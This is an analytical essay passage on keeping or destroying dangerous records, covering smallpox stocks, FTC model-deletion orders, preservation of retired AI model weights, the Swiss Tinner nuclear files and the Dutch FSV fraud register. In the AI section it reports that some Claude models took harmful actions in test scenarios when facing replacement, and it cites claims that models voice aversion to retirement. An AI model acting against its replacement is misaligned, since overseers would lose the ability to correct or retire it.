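Doubling either the leak rate or the harm shortens the period by ten years. A tenfold error in either one changes the result by 33 years, and a custodian could easily be wrong by that much about a rate it can't measure. The calculation is therefore too unreliable to set a date, but it can show which disagreements matter. Two officials who put the leak rate at 0.1 and 0.5 percent can agree to keep the files for the next decade if they both expect a leak to harm 2,000 people, but they can't agree if they both expect it to harm 20,000.

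The numbers depend on some unstated judgments. In this calculation, helping one resident prove a wrong counts as much as sparing another from detention. Most people would probably give the detention more weight, which has the same effect as raising H. The calculation also has the evidence losing value smoothly, whereas Paraguay's files were of little use to the victims while the dictatorship lasted and became very valuable when it ended.

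The harm can also shrink with time. People on a list of protesters move away, give up politics or die. If the harm and the value both halve every ten years, waiting doesn't change which is greater. The city should destroy the files now if the expected harm exceeds the benefit, and otherwise it can keep them indefinitely. A weapon design is a worse case, because it loses value as evidence but still works as well as ever.

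### Smallpox at two sites

One of the longest public arguments over whether to keep something dangerous is about the variola virus, which causes smallpox. The Independent recounts that after the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated the disease, laboratories destroyed their stocks or handed them over. The remaining samples ended up at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. The argument is about defensive research, the finality of destruction and the risk of a leak. The right to know plays no part, because no court needs the virus as evidence.

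WHO's members have decided several times that the smallpox virus should be destroyed, but the stocks still exist. In 1994 a WHO committee of ten experts agreed unanimously that the danger of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the virus's research value, especially as scientists had alternatives to the live virus, according to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, backed destruction. In 1999 it let the two sites keep their stocks until 2002 at the latest. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003) describes that permission as "temporary", but the Assembly extended it when it ran out. In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, but only after research had produced the results needed for public health.

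In its latest decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for continued research, and it plans to review the matter in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

Supporters of keeping the live smallpox virus point to what research on it has produced. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that in July 2018 US regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox, and that the work may also help against mpox, a related disease that still infects people. But the case for keeping the virus had narrowed by then. According to the same report, most members of WHO's advisory committee saw no need for live virus in developing safer vaccines beyond the studies already approved, and the committee was divided on whether diagnostic tests required it. A majority still wanted it for developing antiviral drugs, and thought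 it important to have a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. US regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021, and the virus was still kept. Such research has no obvious end, because another drug or a better test would nearly always be worth having.

Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, told The Independent before an earlier vote that he wanted to "destroy the virus and be done with it". The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, makes the same demand in its commentary *Smallpox eradication*. The group notes that WHO's inspectors keep finding things to improve at both sites, and it doubts that vaccine stocks would be large enough, or fairly distributed, in an outbreak.

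Since then, scientists have become able to build viruses from published genetic sequences, which has weakened the arguments on both sides. The Scientist quotes Inger Damon, a CDC virologist, and her co-authors as writing that this ability makes the final destruction of the virus itself problematic. Destroying the stocks in Atlanta and Novosibirsk would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. The loss to research would also be less final, since governments could in principle have the virus re-created, although WHO's rules currently forbid anyone to try.

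PHM mistakenly says that nobody had sequenced the virus by 1996, and calls it ironic that destroying the stocks then would have prevented this risk. Scientists had published complete genomes by 1994, so destruction in 1996 would have come too late. The underlying point is still useful to any custodian. Researchers who study a dangerous holding also produce copies and descriptions of it, and destroying the original doesn't remove them.

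Forgotten copies are another problem. In June 2014 someone found 16 decades-old vials, labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it, in a different American facility. The CDC tested them and found live virus in six. For decades, then, there had been smallpox outside the two approved sites without WHO knowing. If the Assembly had ordered those sites to destroy their stocks in 1999, the world would have believed the virus was gone while some remained in an unguarded storeroom.

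The policy depends on outsiders checking the holders. WHO must approve any research with the live virus in advance, and no other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of its genome. Inspectors are supposed to visit each site every two years, but WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to the Russian site between February 2019 and October 2023, and none to the American one between May 2019 and May 2022.

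Politics may now be a bigger threat to the inspections than missed visits. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the United States left WHO on January 22, 2026. A letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026) warned that leaving increases the risk to Americans, partly because WHO sets the standards for both smallpox sites. The arrangement has survived so far. Inspectors spent five days at the CDC that spring, and WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing that needed immediate correction. But the country hosting them is no longer a WHO member, which is a reason not to assume in the leak calculation that p will stay the same for sixty years.

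### Orders to delete unlawfully built models

Sometimes a regulator decides for the holder. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

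Deleting only the data would have left these companies with working models, just as the invented city could still score people after destroying its training table.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid involved the material most like that in a restricted archive. Rite Aid had used face recognition to alert staff to shoppers it had previously linked to theft or other trouble. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, after which employees followed people around the shop, searched them or told them to leave. The settlement banned the company from using such technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the system's images and any models derived from them.

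Those deletions protect shoppers from the system, but they remove the best way to test how it worked. As with Rotterdam's model, an expert who wanted to check for racial bias would need the system itself, not just the paperwork. FTC orders of this kind usually contain an exception for material that another law or a court requires the company to keep. The exception helps someone who has already sued, but it does little for someone who hasn't yet found out that the system flagged her, and nothing for a historian.

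A regulator could address this by requiring the company to give a sealed copy to a court or another neutral custodian before deleting its own. The company would lose the benefit of the model, which is the purpose of the order, but the proof would survive. However, the people in the pictures never agreed to any copy, and parents especially may reasonably want every copy of their children's data deleted. The regulator would also have to weigh the risk of a leak again for the new custodian. The case for a sealed copy is therefore strongest where many people may have claims they don't know about yet, as with Rite Aid, and weakest where the wrong was mainly collecting the data and the people affected already know about it.

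### Preserving retired AI models

AI companies regularly withdraw old models because every model they keep available ties up computers. They can usually choose whether to keep the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

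Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users value a particular model, even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make this less likely. Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though Anthropic calls this reason the most speculative. It has also promised to interview each model before retirement and store the transcripts with the weights, but it has not promised to act on what the model asks for.

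Anthropic wants to be able to run the models again, perhaps for the public, which is nearly the opposite of a restricted archive's aim. None of its reasons for keeping the weights is about proving what a model did, but the weights would still be valuable evidence. If someone claimed in 2035 that a model from 2025 had given worse medical advice to women, investigators could ask it the same questions again. To do this properly, they would also need the instructions and filters that companies put around a model, which change its answers and which the promise doesn't mention.

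Anthropic has since changed the promise in two ways, in a document that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. It now makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, which would include an order like the one against Everalbum. Anthropic also says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist.

Anthropic did more than preserve the weights of Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but left it available to paying subscribers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not promise to do the same for other models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still repeated the commitment to preserve weights and listed six more models retired between February and August.

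Critics mostly want more than preservation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised Anthropic's promise as better than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but wanted people to have some way of using the old models. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to retirement itself, arguing that many models, especially older ones, express a strong aversion to it. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of what it wants, if it wants anything, because training shapes them. Anthropic concedes that the setting of its interviews can also bias the responses. But if Starlight is right, storing the weights doesn't answer the objection, because nobody is running the model.

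The risk of theft gets less attention. In its announcement, Anthropic calls keeping the weights a "low-cost first step" and does not mention that someone might steal them. This omission is probably reasonable for most old models. The harm of a leak depends on how much the stolen model adds to what a thief could get elsewhere, and that amount shrinks quickly once anyone can download a better model. In terms of the city example, H falls faster than the value of the evidence, so the case for keeping the weights grows stronger with time. A model with a rare and dangerous skill would be an exception, because its weights could stay harmful until something comparable was freely available. A promise to keep every model treats both kinds the same way.

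The promise also depends on Anthropic surviving. If the company failed, its creditors might want to sell the weights, and the buyer would be the kind of later holder that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn about. Anthropic has not named anyone who would take the weights instead.

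## A decision examined: the Swiss nuclear smuggling files

In 2008, before a nuclear smuggling case came to trial, Swiss officials destroyed the papers and data that police had seized, because the files included plans for building a nuclear weapon. The suspects were an engineer, Friedrich Tinner, and his sons Urs and Marco. Prosecutors believed that the family had supplied the network of A. Q. Khan, who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and later sold Libya enrichment equipment and a weapon design.

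Most of what is publicly known about the decision comes from the Swiss parliament's Control Delegation (DélCdG in French), whose six members oversee the secret services. The government may not withhold information from them on grounds of secrecy. The delegation's *Affaire Tinner* (2009) covers events up to the autumn of 2008. The annual report of its parent committees, the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen (2010), covers the following year. By then the delegation was arguing with the government over the files, so the second account is partly one side's version.

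### Weapon plans among the business papers

Police searched the Tinners' home in November 2004. The prosecutors then asked experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, to assess the technical papers. In spring 2006 the experts found the weapon plans, which witnesses later put at 200 to 220 pages, or 30 to 40 computer files. The Tinners also had drawings of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, and many ordinary business records such as bank statements and shipping papers.

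The Swiss justice minister heard about the weapon plans that July from his American counterpart. In October a working group of officials realised that the originals of the seized data were still at the Tinners' home. Police went back for them and collected so much other material, including many duplicates, that the amount of data multiplied. They wanted to secure the material, not study it, so they didn't ask for extra staff to sort it, and a year later the weapon plans were still mixed in with the shipping papers.

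The working group did improve security. The federal police took charge of storage, and anyone who wanted to see the papers had to be authorised and escorted by a second authorised person. The lead prosecutor could read them but not copy them.

The United States did not want Switzerland to keep the plans. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Switzerland joined in 1977, only five states may have nuclear weapons, and the United States is one of them. On 2 November 2006 the American government offered to store the sensitive papers itself and give the Swiss access to them for the prosecution. Libya had handed over its own weapon plans in much the same way in 2004, under IAEA seal. The Swiss minister considered the offer incompatible with his country's sovereignty, and his ministry did not mention the offer in any of its proposals to the rest of the government.

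### The order to destroy everything

By October 2007 the Americans were no longer willing to wait for the end of the trial. On 14 November the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, ordered officials to destroy everything seized from the Tinners, including all copies.

The justice ministry had considered destroying only the weapon plans, but gave four reasons against it. Sorting the files would take a lot of work and might still miss something. It would also need more experts, so more people would see the plans. Even then, Switzerland couldn't be certain it was meeting its treaty obligations. Finally, the Americans had argued that enrichment technology could help someone build a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. This last reason was weak, because according to some of the government's own experts, enrichment would not make such a bomb more effective.

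The ministry told the government that destroying everything would leave almost nothing of the case against the Tinners, and that the authorities would have to drop it.

IAEA inspectors examined the material in December 2007 and found new information about the Khan network's business relations. They proposed destroying the weapon and enrichment papers first and keeping the rest, which might identify members of the network who were still unknown. Switzerland's chief prosecutor also asked for destruction in stages, and the government agreed on 13 February 2008. But the detailed plan that the new justice minister approved the next day allowed officials to destroy anything that no longer interested the IAEA, whether or not the court might need it. The inspectors picked out about 20 binders, most of them concerning a different suspect. Officials destroyed everything else between 25 and 27 February,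 and the 20 binders on 6 June.

The investigating magistrate, whose job was to prepare the case for trial, opened his inquiry in March 2008, after the first round. He could read the 20 binders but only take notes by hand. As DélCdG points out, it was hard to find anything useful that way in a mass of technical and transport papers. In late April he told the ministry that he no longer needed to see the binders. He then asked the federal police to help him find copies of the destroyed papers elsewhere. The director of the Federal Office of Police forbade it, and the government supported him.

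### Why the order failed the test

The Federal Council relied on two articles of the constitution because no ordinary Swiss law lets the government remove evidence from a criminal investigation. One allows it to act when the country's interests abroad require it, and the other when a serious disturbance to public order or security exists or is imminent. A decision under either article must be necessary, urgent, justified by an overriding public interest and proportionate to its aim. The delegation examined whether the November 2007 order met these conditions.

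A measure is necessary only if nothing milder would work. The delegation accepted that destroying the plans would remove the danger they posed, but it found that the police could have guarded them more closely instead. The heads of the justice and police offices had inspected the store and thought it inadequate for the long term, though neither denied that it could be improved. The American offer to store the plans was another milder option. There was also no sign that anyone was after the plans. Strangers had approached a few officials in the street or made anonymous calls, but nobody could link these incidents to the files, and none occurred after 2006.

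The order was not urgent either, because the justice minister had known about the plans for sixteen months. By 1 November 2006 his ministry had all the information on which the government based its decision a year later.

The government saw a public interest in obeying the treaty and in good relations with the United States. The delegation read the treaty as forbidding Switzerland to keep weapon plans permanently, but not to hold them for a limited time as evidence. It reasoned that if even temporary possession were banned, a state could never prosecute anyone for trading in such plans, which would defeat the treaty's purpose. On foreign relations, the delegation could not identify any concrete harm that Switzerland would have suffered by waiting for a verdict. The record of the government's meeting did not show that ministers had weighed such harm against the independence of the courts.

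The order was disproportionate mainly because it covered so much. It included the Tinners' bank statements, which couldn't help anyone build a bomb and were destroyed only because nobody had separated them from the plans. The ministry had worried that sorting might miss a dangerous page. The delegation replied that prosecutors could never be sure they had seized every copy anyway, and that officials could have destroyed all the papers together once the judgment was final.

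These findings are most convincing for the ordinary papers. The plans alone are a harder case, since even a small chance of a leak may be too much when it could lead to a nuclear weapon. But the best evidence against the government's argument is that it waited sixteen months, which it would hardly have done if it believed that even a small risk was too much.

### A forgotten copy and the IAEA's answer

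On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case found another set of the papers in his office's archive. It consisted of the federal police's final report of May 2006 and 39 binders of annexes, including weapon plans. The police had been copying the report for their own use and asked whether the prosecutor's office wanted a set too. Someone in the administration said yes, to save the office from copying it later, without telling the lead prosecutor. The binders went into the archive because there was no room elsewhere, and people forgot about them. The room had a lock and an alarm, but the plans had been there for more than two years without the special protection given to the other copies.

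This time the government decided to make most of the papers available for the trial. It asked the IAEA to pick out and take away the "NPT-relevant" ones, a term that, according to the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen, appears neither in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) nor in the IAEA's own vocabulary. In March 2009 an IAEA expert marked the weapon plans and the enrichment papers, but said it was not for him to decide what Switzerland could lawfully keep. The government put that question to the agency's headquarters.

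The IAEA answered on 10 June 2009. It said each state must determine its own obligations under a treaty. In principle, a state without nuclear weapons should not possess documents about making them, but it matters how and why the state obtained them, and Switzerland had obtained these for a prosecution. The IAEA said access should be strictly limited to people who cannot do without it. Once the documents had served their purpose, no further access could be justified, and destroying them would be the safest way to keep them out of reach. The IAEA had no legal objection to Switzerland keeping the enrichment papers, which most states control through their own laws. It declined to take any of the sensitive papers.

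On this view, the right to possess the plans lasts only as long as the purpose that justifies it. The rule works for a trial, which ends, but not for historical research, which has no fixed end, so a custodian who followed it strictly could never keep weapon plans in a permanent archive. The rule also gave the Swiss government an odd advantage. The delegation conceded that once the government had ruled out using the plans in court, the prosecution was no longer a lawful reason for Switzerland to keep them, and parliament's wish to examine them was not a sufficient one.

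### Placeholders and handwritten notes

On 24 June 2009 the government decided to destroy 103 pages of weapon plans and replace them with placeholders, pages that describe a removed document without reproducing its dangerous content. The courts, the prosecutors, the accused and their lawyers could read the placeholders and the enrichment papers and take notes by hand, but could not make copies. After the trial the ministry would destroy the enrichment papers too.

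When the ministry announced the decision, it cited the IAEA's opinion that destruction was the safest course. But the IAEA meant destruction after the plans had served their purpose, and the trial had not yet begun.

The Federal Criminal Court, which would try the case, objected the same day. It wanted the plans kept until the proceedings ended, because it could not rule out that placeholders would be inadequate for a fair trial. The delegation agreed and added that a sovereign state should be able to keep fewer than a hundred pages safe.

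In July an IAEA expert compared the placeholders with the originals. He confirmed that they described the pages correctly and that the ministry had removed only the most dangerous pages. This check was important because the ministry that wrote the placeholders also wanted to get rid of the plans, and nobody could have compared the two after the originals were gone.

The ministry argued that prosecutors could use the placeholders to judge the significance of the missing pages. That is reasonable if the question is whether the Tinners had a drawing of a particular component, but less convincing if the defence wants to show that the drawing was useless. The same IAEA expert said that the plans did not contain everything needed to build a weapon, whereas Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reported in 2006 that experts considered them practically complete. A lawyer who wanted to explore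 that disagreement would need the drawings, or at least an independent expert who had seen them.

The rule on handwritten notes had already made the 20 binders hard to use. It works better for a small set of papers that someone has already sorted, and the magistrate could read the enrichment papers in early August. But the delegation found the restriction absurd, because the government was denying a magistrate papers that Swiss law allowed any private person or company to keep, though not to export freely.

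### The search at the federal police

By then the magistrate had tried to take the files by force. He had learned of the forgotten copy only on 1 April, when the government made it public, because the head of the Federal Office of Justice had forbidden the prosecutors to tell him. He received 24 of the 39 binders on 7 May. On 2 July he ordered the government to hand over the rest, and on 6 July it refused.

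The Federal Criminal Court ruled on 8 July that he should obtain the papers by force if the government continued to resist. He was to seal them to protect their secrecy. The next day he searched the premises of the federal police and the federal security service with the help of the Bern cantonal police. He did not reach the files, but he took a safe that he believed held the keys to them.

The justice ministry (EJPD, its German initials) declared his order void. In its press release of 10 July, *Fall Tinner* (2009), the ministry said that the files remained under the government's sole control and that nobody could appeal against a decision of this kind. In practice the government won because it controlled the room, the guards and the files, and the court's ruling could not change that. Dividing the keys among several holders is meant to prevent one party to a dispute from having such control.

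The delegation also had trouble getting access. When its vice-president went to inspect one of the binders on 3 July, the federal police official in charge at first demanded the minister's consent, although the law gave the delegation access without it. The government later accepted this right.

### The government's defence and the suspicion of a cover-up

The government's case was stronger in 2009 than in 2007 because it no longer proposed to destroy bank statements or shipping papers, and the IAEA had identified the dangerous pages. The ministry argued that plans in the wrong hands could lead to nuclear weapons that would destabilise regions and endanger millions of lives, and that the constitution makes the government responsible for the country's security. Compared with that danger, losing some evidence against three men can seem minor. The ministry also made a fair point about accountability.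 In a statement of 17 June, the EJPD said that parliament's right to inspect did not include a right to share in decisions, because this would blur who was responsible for them. The government agreed that it should use its emergency powers sparingly, but said it had acted lawfully throughout.

Switzerland did not have the only copy, which weakens the security argument. According to the justice minister, six American agents had searched a Tinner home in June 2003 and copied all the electronic data. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* cites a report by a Washington research institute that a Pakistani design had turned up on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and several other cities. Destroying the Swiss pages had some value because it removed one possible source of a leak, but it could not undo the design's spread.

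Many people suspected a different motive. A diplomat quoted by Crail thought the destruction was meant to "erase evidence of Tinner collusion" with Western intelligence, and said that a country that guards so many secret bank accounts could "guard a few CDs". The Americans had told Swiss officials in 2004 that the Tinners had also worked for the United States and had helped to break up the network. They later asked Switzerland not to reveal or prosecute this work, and in August 2007 the Swiss government refused permission to prosecute the Tinners or the American agents for the political offences involved.

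This suspicion persisted because of Binder 10, one of the 39, which dealt with the Tinners' cooperation with the American intelligence services. On 2 July 2009 the delegation received a correction to the government's decision of 24 June. The correction added this binder to the papers to be destroyed. According to a second correction, the government had meant only to withhold the binder from the trial. The ministry then stated publicly that the papers it planned to destroy included no intelligence documents.

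The delegation did not establish that there was a cover-up. It concluded that American pressure seemed to have worried the government more than the danger of the plans spreading. It also reported that the minister's talks with the Americans had made obvious both countries' interest in destroying all the evidence, but it left out what was said because the government had a legitimate claim to secrecy. The Americans offered to give Swiss prosecutors access to the plans, which they probably would not have done if they had simply wanted the evidence to disappear. But the offer covered only the sensitive papers, and payment records could reveal more about an informer than a drawing of a bomb could.

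By destroying the files, the government made this suspicion much harder to disprove. It also let Khan use their loss in his defence. According to Crail, he claimed in May 2008 that the documents would have gone a long way towards proving that he had not sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### How the case ended

The government held off destroying the plans in July 2009 and kept them until the judgments were final. According to the Schweizer Parlament, the indictment came in December 2011 and the judgment on 25 September 2012. The court accepted a plea bargain, so nobody had to test at a contested trial whether the placeholders were good enough. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that Friedrich Tinner received a suspended sentence of two years, while Urs was sentenced to 50 months and Marco to 41 months. The sons had already spent so long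 in detention that neither returned to prison.

In March 2013 the government announced that the ministry had destroyed the remaining plans and enrichment papers under IAEA supervision, except a few enrichment papers that the IAEA had requested. Swissinfo reports 58 pages of weapon information rather than 103, but both figures describe the same plans, because the minister had told the delegation in August 2009 that 58 pages remained once duplicates were removed. Swissinfo also dates the first destruction to 2007, the year it was ordered, but officials carried it out in 2008.

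| Material | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Most of what police seized from the Tinners | Destroyed 25–27 February 2008 |
| About 20 binders set aside for the IAEA | Destroyed 6 June 2008 |
| 24 of the 39 binders in the forgotten copy | Given to the magistrate on 7 May 2009 |
| Weapon plans in the forgotten copy: 103 pages, or 58 without duplicates | Replaced by placeholders for the trial; destroyed by March 2013 |
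| Enrichment papers in the forgotten copy | Open to the magistrate from August 2009, for handwritten notes only; destroyed by March 2013, apart from a few given to the IAEA |

The magistrate would have had far less evidence without the forgotten copy. The prosecution benefited from the kind of filing mistake that custodians of dangerous material most need to avoid.

### What a custodian can learn from it

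A custodian should sort dangerous material as soon as it arrives. The federal police estimated that sorting everything seized from the Tinners would take several person-years, and by November 2007 this had become the main argument for destroying all of it. The delegation thought the work could have been finished in time if the government had ordered it at the end of 2006. The forgotten copy was much smaller, and one IAEA expert marked its sensitive pages in three days. Sorting does let more people see the plans, as the ministry said, but using the IAEA experts who had already seen them would have added little risk.

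The custodian also needs a list of every copy, and should start it when the first copy is made. The delegation held the head of the Federal Office of Justice responsible for the oversight, because he had led the destruction without checking systematically where officials had created, forwarded, copied and stored the files. Besides the binders in the prosecutor's archive, he missed copies that had reached the courts during the Tinners' appeals. In April 2009 the Federal Criminal Court wrote to the justice minister asking how to protect the papers it held, and got no reply. The ministry later said the letter had never arrived.

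A city that decides to destroy a list of scores would probably have the same trouble. It could easily delete the list from its own server, but a contractor may have a test version, a lawyer may have attached several pages to an appeal, and a clerk may have printed the whole list to avoid asking for it again.

It is best to settle how the courts will get access to evidence before anyone decides to destroy it. The delegation consulted an outside expert and concluded that existing criminal procedure offered enough ways to use the plans safely at a trial. It urged the government several times to work out the details with the court, but the government never held those talks. The government kept the plans until after the judgment, as the court had asked, but only after a police search and months of public argument.

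The reasons for destroying something dangerous should also be recorded. To keep the case secret, the ministry avoided producing documents and minutes about it. The delegation found no trace of several proposals that the working group had made to the minister, and concluded that officials had destroyed the proposals as soon as they had served their purpose. It asked the government to put every secret decision in writing, and the government replied that the law already required this. Because the officials who destroyed the files left fairly complete records, the delegation could reconstruct how they had done it much better than how the government had come to order it.

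## Separating the evidence from the working system

The Swiss government destroyed the Tinners' bank statements because nobody had separated them from the weapon plans. A custodian can avoid this by separating the parts of a holding in a fixed order. The order matters because an early mistake can permanently destroy evidence.

### The order of work

1. Stop use. Withdraw every user's permission, and cut off any other system that draws on this one.
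2. Freeze the state. Copy the whole system as it stands, errors included, before anyone cleans or corrects it, and turn off automatic deletion.
3. List every copy, including back-ups, exports, test versions, email attachments and whatever contractors or other agencies received.
4. Record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that later proves whether the file has changed.
5. Split the holding into evidence and working parts. Where a single document is both, a placeholder can stand in for the dangerous pages.
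6. Store apart the parts that would run if someone put them together.
7. Keep a record of the work itself: who did each step, when, on whose orders, and what they deleted.

Freezing comes before the search for copies because the search can take months, during which routine deletion would continue. Splitting comes after hashing so that the custodian can prove the parts once formed the original.

### What a hash proves

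A standard formula computes the hash from the contents of the file. One widely used formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

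Suppose a custodian records the hash of a list on the day of the freeze. Thirty years later, a court computes the hash of the list it has received. If the two hashes match, the list is unchanged. If they differ, something has changed, but the hashes don't show what.

A hash can reveal only changes made after it was recorded, so it can't show that an official altered the list a week earlier. Anyone who can change both the file and the recorded hash can also hide an alteration by replacing both. The custodian should therefore deposit the hashes with somebody else, such as a court or a notary, on the day they are recorded. This is safe for most dangerous files, but not for very short or predictable ones, because an outsider can hash one guess after another until a hash matches. If a file contained only a resident's name and a whole-number score from 0 to 100, an outsider who knew the name could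 find the score in at most 101 guesses. Researchers can also produce different files with the same hash under the older formulas MD5 and SHA-1, so an archive that lasts for decades will have to add new hashes before the old formula fails.

Hashes also help with the list of copies, because searching a server for the same hash finds every exact duplicate. The search misses copies saved in another format or cut down to a few columns, the kind the Dutch tax authority later struggled to trace.

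### A register of suspicions

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, used its Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV), a register of risk signals, until 27 February 2020. FSV did not make predictions itself, but some risk models drew on it. *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), by the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the register in detail. Each entry had an identification number, some fixed fields, a large box for free text and sometimes an attachment, such as an email or a photo. The information came from anonymous tips, the police, municipalities and the tax authority's automated rules for picking out suspicious tax returns and benefit claims, which supplied many of the entries.

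KPMG's *Rapportage verwerking van risicosignalen voor toezicht* (2020), commissioned by the authority, explains that an entry in the FSV register was only a possible sign of risk that someone still had to investigate. But officials often didn't record the outcome, so the suspicion stayed in the register even after an investigation had cleared the person. Some staff ticked the box marked "fraud" before anyone had established fraud. Others could see only whether a person was in FSV, not why.

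The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counted 542,284 entries in FSV going back to 2000, on at least 244,273 people and some 85,000 companies and other legal entities. Officials entered 1,782 of the people when they were children. Most of the people never knew they were in FSV. Being listed could lead to closer checks, and the tax authority automatically refused some people a payment plan because of it.

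The Dutch finance ministry told parliament in *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen* that 4,249 staff had had access to FSV, 930 of whom could also change entries. The regulator found 5,123 staff with active authorisation in FSV's user table. Both figures are far above the 1,300 or so users that the authority needed, according to a check in May 2019.

The regulator found that the authority had never clearly defined FSV's purpose, had no legal basis for it, and had kept inaccurate data for too long with poor security. It also found the authority had consulted the ministry's data protection officer too late. In April 2022 it fined the authority 3.7 million euros, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023).

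### Cleaned first, secured afterwards

The authority's first attempt to restrict FSV shows why permissions need to be withdrawn. In May 2019 it changed the start of FSV's internal web address from "fsv" to "fsv2" and gave the new address only to staff who needed it. The authority meant this as an emergency measure until it could withdraw the other users' permissions, but it never withdrew them. FSV had no separate password, so those users could still get in by learning or guessing the new address.

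On 27 February 2020, after journalists had asked about FSV, the authority took it offline and deleted every entry recorded before 2014, 52 percent of the total. The evidence survived in a back-up from the previous day, which the authority moved to a secured environment on 2 March. These dates come from *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Leijten, Vijlbrief and Van Huffelen, 2020), a set of parliamentary questions answered by two junior finance ministers. The ministers said that the back-up would be used for accountability, audits and research, and would let staff answer people who asked to see their data. They added that it was not in the "digital vault" that the questioner, Renske Leijten, had asked about.

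Without this back-up, the register would have contained no record that some 111,000 people had ever been in it. The deletion may also have been premature. The authority had applied a seven-year retention period, but after the regulator's investigation it concluded that the period for most entries was twelve years. More than nine-tenths of the deleted entries dated from 2008 or later, so under a twelve-year period they were not yet due for destruction.

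The authority kept both the cleaned and the uncleaned version. As the Ministerie van Financiën explained, the head of the tax authority, the head of the benefits service or both had to approve each copy. The tax authority's chief information security officer oversaw the procedure and decided who could use the copy made to answer people's requests. By autumn 2020 that copy was in use, and the privacy regulator had a copy for its investigation. The ministry also planned to give the relevant part to the organisation compensating parents whom the benefits service had treated unfairly. Copies are kept until nobody needs them for these purposes, and the security officer periodically reviews whether any can be deleted. These limits on use are sensible, but all the officials who apply them work under the ministry whose conduct the files record.

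Finding the other copies took much longer. In September 2020 staff discovered an "archive" inside FSV itself, according to Belastingdienst's *Toelichting specifieke onderwerpen* (2021). When users deleted an entry, FSV had only moved it there, where they couldn't see it. The tax authority had to correct the totals it had given parliament and reopen requests it had already answered, though none of the hidden entries turned out to concern those requests.

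Staff had also been able to export search results to spreadsheets, and it's impossible to tell from the logs whether they did. When the authority asked its employees about lists containing risk signals or nationality, it found 211 lists and six applications. By January 2023 it had also found 47 internal emails with lists that mostly showed whether people were in FSV. In 2013 it had used a copy of the FSV database to fill a risk model for benefits. Until November 2019 it also used a fixed list from FSV to help flag applications for VAT numbers, and turning off FSV would not have affected a list like that.

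In April 2023 the ministry and the national archivist declared FSV a "hotspot", which exempts records about it from routine destruction. The state secretary did not specify whether this covers the register itself. Belastingdienst's *Burgers informeren over hun FSV-registratie en de reden daarvan*, which covers events up to September 2023, states that the authority keeps the FSV data only for research or legal purposes.

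### The data that outlived RAM

The Risk Analysis Model (RAM) combined data from 72 sources, including FSV and its predecessor, and let staff search and analyse it. In 2016 it had 125 authorised users, 31 of whom used it daily, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's internal note to the ministers, *Wob-verzoek RTL Nieuws over bijzondere persoonsgegevens* (2022).

The authority "froze and closed" RAM on 25 May 2018, the day the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply, and later removed the application. But part of the data, including people's first and second nationality, stayed in a separate analysis environment, where at least twenty staff could still use it. Staff said they had used the data to analyse charities, among other things, but the environment logged only part of what they did. The authority withdrew access at the start of 2021 and deleted the data that month,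 after a search for nationality data found it.

The RAM data stayed in use for two and a half years after the official shutdown. The authority then deleted it before anyone had decided whether an investigation would need it. In May 2023 the state secretary was still deciding whether to investigate RAM's effects on citizens and businesses. Other copies may survive, because the ministry found that staff had also made limited use of RAM databases elsewhere. A custodian would have prevented both the continued use and the deletion by freezing the data in 2018 and moving it out of the analysts' reach.

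### What records alone can answer

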